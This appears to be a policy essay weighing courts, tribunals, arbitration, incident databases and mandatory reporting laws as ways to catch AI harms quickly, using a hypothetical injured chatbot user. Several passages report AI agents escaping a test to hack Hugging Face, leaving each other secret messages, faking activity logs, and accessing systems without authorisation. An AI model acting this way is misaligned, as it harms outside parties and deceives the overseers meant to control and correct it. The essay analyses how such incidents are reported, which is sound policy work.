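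Special masters have 240 days to decide, not counting certain pauses. If they miss the deadline, the claimant can leave the programme and sue. Yet in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed more than 9,800 claims filed since 1999 and found that most took years. The programme's target for the average claim was about three and a half years. Many claimants have injuries that aren't on the list, so they need medical experts to prove the cause. The law also allows only eight special masters.

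Special masters publish their decisions and must follow the rulings of the appeals court above them, but not one another's. The decisions are mainly about whether a vaccine caused an injury, not whether the manufacturer could have made it safer. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that people can't raise that second question by suing vaccine makers over design defects. A similar scheme for chatbots might compensate Daniel without anyone asking for the internal test report. It would also need a list of the injuries that chatbots cause and how soon they appear, and researchers don't yet know enough to write one.

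American patent review has a deadline that officials meet. A company can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel a competitor's patent by arguing that the invention was obvious or not new. The patent office takes about six months to decide whether to accept the petition. Three technically trained judges then have one year to rule and publish detailed reasons, though they can extend the deadline by six months for good cause. If they cancel part of a patent and the owner loses any appeal, nobody has to respect that part any more, including companies that weren't involved in the case.

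The board can work this fast because Congress kept the question narrow. Challengers can rely only on earlier patents and printed publications, which are already public, so discovery is limited. The office can also refuse petitions, usually without appeal, and it began refusing many more in 2025. A tribunal for AI harms could control its workload in the same way, but the cases it refused would produce no signal. It also could not rely on public documents, because the developer would hold the evidence it needed most.

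### The fastest federal court

Lawyers call the Eastern District of Virginia, an ordinary federal court, the "rocket docket" because of its reputation for speed. In the year to September 2025, its median civil trial began 15.6 months after filing, less than half the national figure. Its judges set early trial dates and rarely move them. In Alexandria, the standard schedule lets each side question only five outside witnesses under oath before trial, not counting experts, and parties have 15 days to object to requests for documents. The usual rules of evidence apply and, as in any district court, the rulings bind no other court.

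If Daniel's case moved at this pace, the appeals court would rule about 40 months after his fall instead of 61. Assume again that the weak safeguard has a 90 percent chance of surviving each change of model. If each model lasts 21 months, the chance that the safeguard is still in place at the ruling rises from 73 to 81 percent. If each lasts four months, the chance rises from 21 to 35 percent, which is an improvement, but the ruling could still come ten models late. Daniel would also struggle to sue in Virginia, because he lives in Florida and fell there.

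### Orders before judgment

A judge can sometimes stop a dangerous activity without waiting for a trial. In federal court, someone who wants a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case continues, must satisfy the test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008):

- they are likely to win the case,
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order,
- the balance of hardships favours them, and
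- the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that such harm must be likely, and it lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged. This test is poorly suited to AI catastrophes, because a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening isn't likely, however bad it would be.

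California's state courts are more flexible. Their judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side a wrong interim decision would hurt more, and a strong case on one point can make up for a weak case on the other. A 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected loss of $10 billion, and a plaintiff could ask the judge to weigh that against the developer's lost revenue.

Interim orders can also be slow. Music publishers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in October 2023 and soon asked for a preliminary injunction. In January 2025, more than 14 months after the suit was filed, a federal judge approved an agreement on part of the request. Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against reproducing song lyrics and apply similar ones to future models. Two months later the judge refused to restrict the use of lyrics in training, partly because the publishers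 hadn't shown irreparable harm. The agreement concerned copyright, not safety, but it covered models that didn't exist yet, which a verdict about one model's behaviour rarely does.

A much broader request is now before a California state court in San Francisco. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked another company. It also alleges that AI agents accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation and sent a false report to the Philadelphia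 police. It quotes the companies' warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices. They challenge practices including recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the first responses aren't due until mid-December.

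The practices can continue while the case is pending unless the court grants an interim order, which the plaintiffs must request separately and support with evidence. They must also show that they lost money or property because of the practices. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission. The nonprofits therefore don't need an injured user, and could use near misses as evidence that a practice is unfair.

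Two other obstacles look harder to overcome. A California judge who grants a preliminary injunction must normally require the plaintiffs to put up security, which compensates the defendants if the order turns out to be wrong. A pause at five of the largest AI developers could cost billions of dollars, far more than a nonprofit can guarantee. The order would also have to define which models and work it prohibits, and a definition precise enough to tell the companies what they may do may be out of date within months.

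### A death or a cyberattack in 28 days

Suppose an adjudicator had 28 days to decide a claim over a death linked to a chatbot. Some of the work would be quick. If the developer handed over the model and the chat log on the first day, an expert could replay the conversation a hundred times by the end of the week. The adjudicator could then decide what the chatbot had written, whether the fault recurred and whether the same safeguard was still in use. Those findings might be enough to justify ordering a temporary fix.

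Four weeks would not be enough to decide whether the chatbot caused the death. That takes medical records, testimony from people who knew the victim and the company's internal documents. OpenAI had almost three months to respond to the Raines' complaint, and that response only began the argument about causation. An adjudicator with a four-week deadline would mostly be guessing what would have happened without the chatbot.

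A short deadline also affects the two sides differently than in construction, where both the builder and the client hold the contract and the notices. There, whoever starts the dispute can prepare in advance and surprise the other. After a death linked to a chatbot, the family has the chat log at most, while the developer has the test reports. A 28-day limit would give the developer a reason to delay handing over the reports until time ran out. The adjudicator could respond as Rivers did, by assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the company. The family might then receive compensation, but nobody outside the company would learn what the reports contained.

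A cyberattack by an AI agent would be easier to adjudicate in some ways, because both the developer and the victim may have detailed logs. Within 28 days, an adjudicator could probably establish which systems the agent had entered and who was running it, and order the developer to preserve the evidence. Working out how the agent escaped could take longer. According to Platkin LLP, OpenAI didn't discover the July attack until days after it happened. A full public explanation might also help other attackers. For questions like how the agent escaped, an investigation that doesn't decide liability may be more useful than a fast judgment.

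An adjudicator could therefore make a useful provisional order about a feature that is still running, and leave a court to decide what caused the harm and what compensation is due. As in the construction system, the developer would comply first and argue later, but it couldn't recover revenue lost to an unnecessary fix as easily as a builder can recover a payment.

### AI arbitration in use and on paper

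Some private forums have already adapted to AI. JAMS, an American arbitration company, has had special rules for AI disputes since June 2024. If the AI system itself is in dispute, experts can inspect it only in a secure environment that the developer sets up. That could make the developer less reluctant to let an expert test the chatbot, which would help someone in Daniel's position. But the rules apply only if both sides agree to them, and the proceedings are normally private.

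The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The software analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before making the final decision. This may shorten the time between the last submission and the award, but it doesn't shorten the months that lawyers spend obtaining evidence, which is the larger problem in a case like Daniel's.

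Other ideas are only proposals. For medical AI, Maliha, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh suggested in 2021 that special or no-fault adjudication systems could be one way to compensate injured patients. Amir, Chriki and Omer propose a compensation scheme for bad AI legal advice that would also avoid a lawsuit. Both might pay victims sooner, but a developer would learn from the payments only if someone recorded what had gone wrong and told the developer.

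### The forums on the five tests

The delays below start from the filing or referral, so the time it takes a victim to discover the harm comes on top.

| Forum | Delay | Coverage | Content | Transfer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's online tribunal | Small claims: median 198 days; about two years if they reach a decision | Small claims up to C$5,000, plus a few other kinds of dispute | Public reasons, little technical evidence | Broad principles can apply to later systems, but bind nobody | Order that courts can enforce |
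| UK construction adjudication | Usually 29 to 42 days | Parties to construction contracts | Confidential | Almost none outside the case | Loser must comply at once, but can go to court later |
| US vaccine programme | 240-day deadline, but usually years | Injuries from covered vaccines | Public findings about cause, not about safer designs | Appeal rulings bind later claims | A public fund pays, not the manufacturer |
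| US patent review | About 18 months | Patent challenges that the office accepts | Detailed public reasons on a narrow question | Limited to the patent in dispute | Cancels all or part of the patent for everyone |
| Eastern District of Virginia | Median of 15.6 months to trial | Lawsuits with a link to the district | Full trial evidence, but less time to gather it | Persuasive only | Damages or an injunction |
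| Preliminary injunction | From days to more than a year | Mainly serious harm that money can't repair | Provisional findings on early evidence | Can cover future models if the order is broad enough | Company must obey immediately |

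## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew, who had heard nothing about it, made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

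No court could have relayed the warning, because the United flight injured no one and so no one had a legal claim. Someone can file an incident report the next day, without an injured plaintiff, a lawyer or proof of fault.

It can also be useful when most people don't bother. Daniel's chatbot gave the same bad advice to 300 people, and one of them sued. Suppose each failure has a 2 percent chance of leading to a report, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report after n failures is

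1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance that at least one failure is reported is 64 percent after 50 failures and 95 percent after 150. A scheme that misses nearly all failures can therefore reveal that a fault exists, although it can't show how common the fault is.

Outsiders can collect incidents from the news, the law can require companies to report them, or people who work with a system can report them in confidence. These methods produce very different results.

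### Databases built from the news

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, and each entry needs at least one report from a third party, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, entry numbers had reached 1,618. The database had added 148 entries in three months, including 11 about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

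The entries partly reflect where the editors look. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local coverage for older cases. In the previous roundup, Atherton described similar searches of Balkan news for incidents the database had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

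The delay varies too. By the end of July, the database had an entry for a Waymo robotaxi that caught fire on July 4. But it took more than a year to add the allegation that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the Florida State University shooting. The *Garcia* ruling came 15 months after the death, so a database isn't always much faster than a court.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to search the news. On December 6, 2026, it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, roughly 12 times as many as the AI Incident Database had in July. The hazards include events that might lead to harm, broadly defined. Recent entries cover a speech by the head of MI6 and a warning from an Anthropic investor about human extinction. Two entries on the same day cover the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

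The OECD entry on GPT-4o shows how much a database can depend on litigation. It draws on news about eight lawsuits and the model's retirement. The plaintiffs allege that the model contributed to suicides, but the entry's AI-generated explanation says that the model's responses "have directly contributed to these harms". An engineer who had read the complaints might mistake this for independent confirmation, but it rests on the same allegations. Journalists find some harms without a lawsuit, as they did with ChatGPT users' delusions in 2025, but they are much less likely to hear about a safeguard that failed without hurting anyone.

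Despite these biases, public databases include many harms that seldom reach a judge, as Yu and colleagues found. A developer can look there for its competitors' problems without waiting for a lawsuit.

### What the law makes developers report

Developers know about many failures before anyone else, so some laws require them to notify an authority. The table draws on AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice.

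| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
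| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No routine publication of individual reports |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In such cases the report goes to the police or another suitable authority. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

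The EU's code is voluntary, but the Act's general duty applies to all developers of the most powerful models, including those that haven't signed the code. Under the code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act also sets reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet because the EU has postponed the rules they depend on.

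In California and New York, a developer must report if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury,
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm,
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury, or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

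The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Daniel's broken back meets none of the four triggers for a report. If he lived in Munich, a developer that had signed the EU's code would probably have to report his injury within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

### The hack that California didn't have to hear about

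The first major test of California's law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why the law might not apply. Three of the triggers require serious harm, leaving only the one about deception. In July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Even if they had, it was hard to show that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries had demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

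More evidence of deception came out after the hearing, too late for the state to consider in its answer. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need an investigation to learn whether a model deceived it, but the law makes deception a condition for the report that might start that investigation. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced dangerous capabilities and safety failures, including in unreleased models.

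The report can also be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of the model. It could leave out how hard it was for the agents to escape and how long the company took to notice. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. The deadlines in both states depend on what the developer has discovered, so poor monitoring delays the report.

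Broader triggers make it harder for companies to know which incidents they must report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled the definition of a reportable incident.

California hasn't published how many notices it has received, and its first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether any developer was complying with the law. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about agents that took over a German website in May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Mission Local reports that California's law didn't cover that incident either.

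The Commission also has more power to follow up. It could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December and could fine them up to 3 percent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). But lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

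California may tighten its rules. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) also says that California needs to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, so a missing report matters more than it would if the law already prescribed detailed safeguards.

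### Why pilots report their own mistakes

After the 1974 crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read each report, sometimes phone for details, remove anything that identifies the person, and add selected reports to a public database. They can also alert the FAA or the airlines to an urgent hazard. If the person reports within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine them or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The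 system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Often only the people who made a mistake know that it almost caused an accident, so punishing them for reporting it would discourage others from coming forward. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to make aviation reports confidential and protect people who filed them from punishment. Reports to its air traffic control service rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by the aviation safety group GAIN. Most of the increase must have come from people who would previously have said nothing, since Danish aviation can't have become 65 times more dangerous in a year.

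A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Its investigators can demand evidence and inspect wreckage. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical knowledge, but nobody representing injured people or insurers can join the investigation. The board publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't order them, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days.

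Nobody has comparable powers over AI developers in the United States. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. It limited their investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Their report gave other developers useful details about the agents but couldn't explain why the company had failed to stop them.

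A confidential system for reporting near misses would also be hard to copy. The FAA can offer pilots protection because it controls their licences. AI engineers don't need a licence, and are more likely to fear losing their jobs or exposing their employer to a lawsuit. California's law protects whistleblowers, but an engineer who wants to admit their own mistake may not think of themselves as a whistleblower.

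It also matters who receives the reports. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page on the state's Office of Emergency Services website links to a portal where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for breaking the reporting law. This arrangement is closer to the FAA's original programme than to NASA's.

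Near misses are also more clearly defined in aviation. Controllers know how far apart two aircraft should be and can measure how close they came. Developers have no comparable way to measure how close a conversation came to persuading someone to stop taking their medicine.

### Whether reporting makes anything safer

One of the clearest successes of incident reporting comes from medicine. American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccine injuries had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. That month, health officials recommended suspending use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies put the risk at about one in 10,000 infants. A lawsuit filed on the day of the first injury would probably still have been years from trial when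 the vaccine was withdrawn.

Fifteen reports were enough because officials knew roughly how many doses doctors had given and how common the condition was in other infants. They could also compare vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. For a chatbot, the developer usually has the best information about use, but even the developer may not know what happened to users afterwards.

Car regulators have tried something closer to an AI reporting system. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. These reports contributed to the agency's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, in which it reviewed 956 crashes. The investigation led Tesla to recall more than two million cars in December 2023 to update their software. Four months later, the agency opened a second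 investigation, into whether the update was enough, partly because it had received reports of 20 crashes involving updated cars.

A company can also leave important facts out of its report. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator could establish the omission because there was video of the crash. There may be no comparable record of a failure inside an AI company.

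The FAA says that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. During that time, an industry and government team used accident and incident data to choose safety improvements. But airlines were also buying better aircraft and installing better warning systems, so nobody can say how much of the drop in risk came from reporting.

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital incident reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often didn't recognise an event as something they should report. Daniel's doctors probably wouldn't either, because they had no reason to suspect a chatbot.

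Under-reporting and missing usage figures can make comparisons meaningless. Suppose chatbot A has 40 reports from 200 million conversations and chatbot B has 10 from 20 million. A has more reports, but B has more per million conversations, 0.5 compared with 0.2. If people report one in ten of A's failures and half of B's, though, A's true rate is 2 failures per million and B's is 1, so A is more dangerous. NHTSA warns of both problems in its crash data. It doesn't adjust the counts for miles driven, and cars that automatically send crash data to their manufacturer generate more reports.

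A report may not lead to any change. California and New York require officials to review developers' reports, but the reporting rules don't require anyone to fix the fault. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, which have to cover how they respond to critical incidents. The states can enforce these frameworks, although developers write most of the details.

### When a report becomes evidence

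A logged incident can help the next victim in court. Suppose that before Daniel's fall, the chatbot's developer had reason to think the chance of such an injury was 1 percent. With a possible loss of $5 million, the expected loss was $50,000, so under Learned Hand's test the company could reasonably skip a safeguard that cost $200,000. Then someone reports that the chatbot told another patient to stop taking epilepsy tablets. If this report raises a reasonable estimate of the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss rises to $500,000, which is more than the safeguard costs, so skipping it would be careless.

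Daniel's lawyers might be able to use the report even if they couldn't use it to prove what had happened to the other patient. A written account by someone who doesn't testify is usually hearsay, but lawyers can offer it to show that the company had received a warning, provided the earlier incident is similar enough to make the warning relevant. An entry in a public database could help in the same way, especially if the lawyers can show that the developer had read it.

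This gives developers a reason not to write things down. Suppose a law with New York's penalties covered Daniel's injury, and filing a report would raise his chance of winning $5 million by 20 percentage points. The report would add $1 million to the developer's expected damages. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so if the state catches one unreported incident in ten, not reporting would cost at most $100,000 in expected penalties.

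Silence could also cost the company more if Daniel's lawyers found out that it had hidden the incident, because a jury might award punitive damages. But reporting would be cheaper only if the company expected this and other consequences to add at least $900,000 to the cost of silence. A larger penalty or more inspections could make up the difference, although Arnold and Llerena warn that badly designed reporting duties can discourage companies from investigating. If a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. They suggest minimum requirements for the assessments, along with anonymous and aggregated reports for some kinds of information.

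Another solution is to limit how plaintiffs can use the reports. Congress has barred them from using the NTSB's reports, including its conclusions about the cause of an accident, in lawsuits for damages, though they can still use its investigators' factual reports. A 2005 law similarly protects safety analyses that hospitals share with specialist organisations, but not the patients' original medical records. Under federal rules, a company's report of an injury involving a medical device is not an admission that the device caused it.

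The American AI laws offer less protection. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests, but those exemptions don't by themselves stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in discovery. New York's law creates no new right for victims to sue, but it leaves their existing rights intact and lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible.

Too much protection would hurt people like Daniel. A developer might label every embarrassing test a safety report to keep it confidential, much as companies have used lawyers to shield investigations of data breaches. Legislators could avoid this by protecting the explanation a developer writes for other companies while leaving the underlying chat logs and test results open to discovery. Daniel could then use the test showing that the safeguard weakened after two hundred messages, and the developer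 could warn its competitors without giving his lawyers a written admission.
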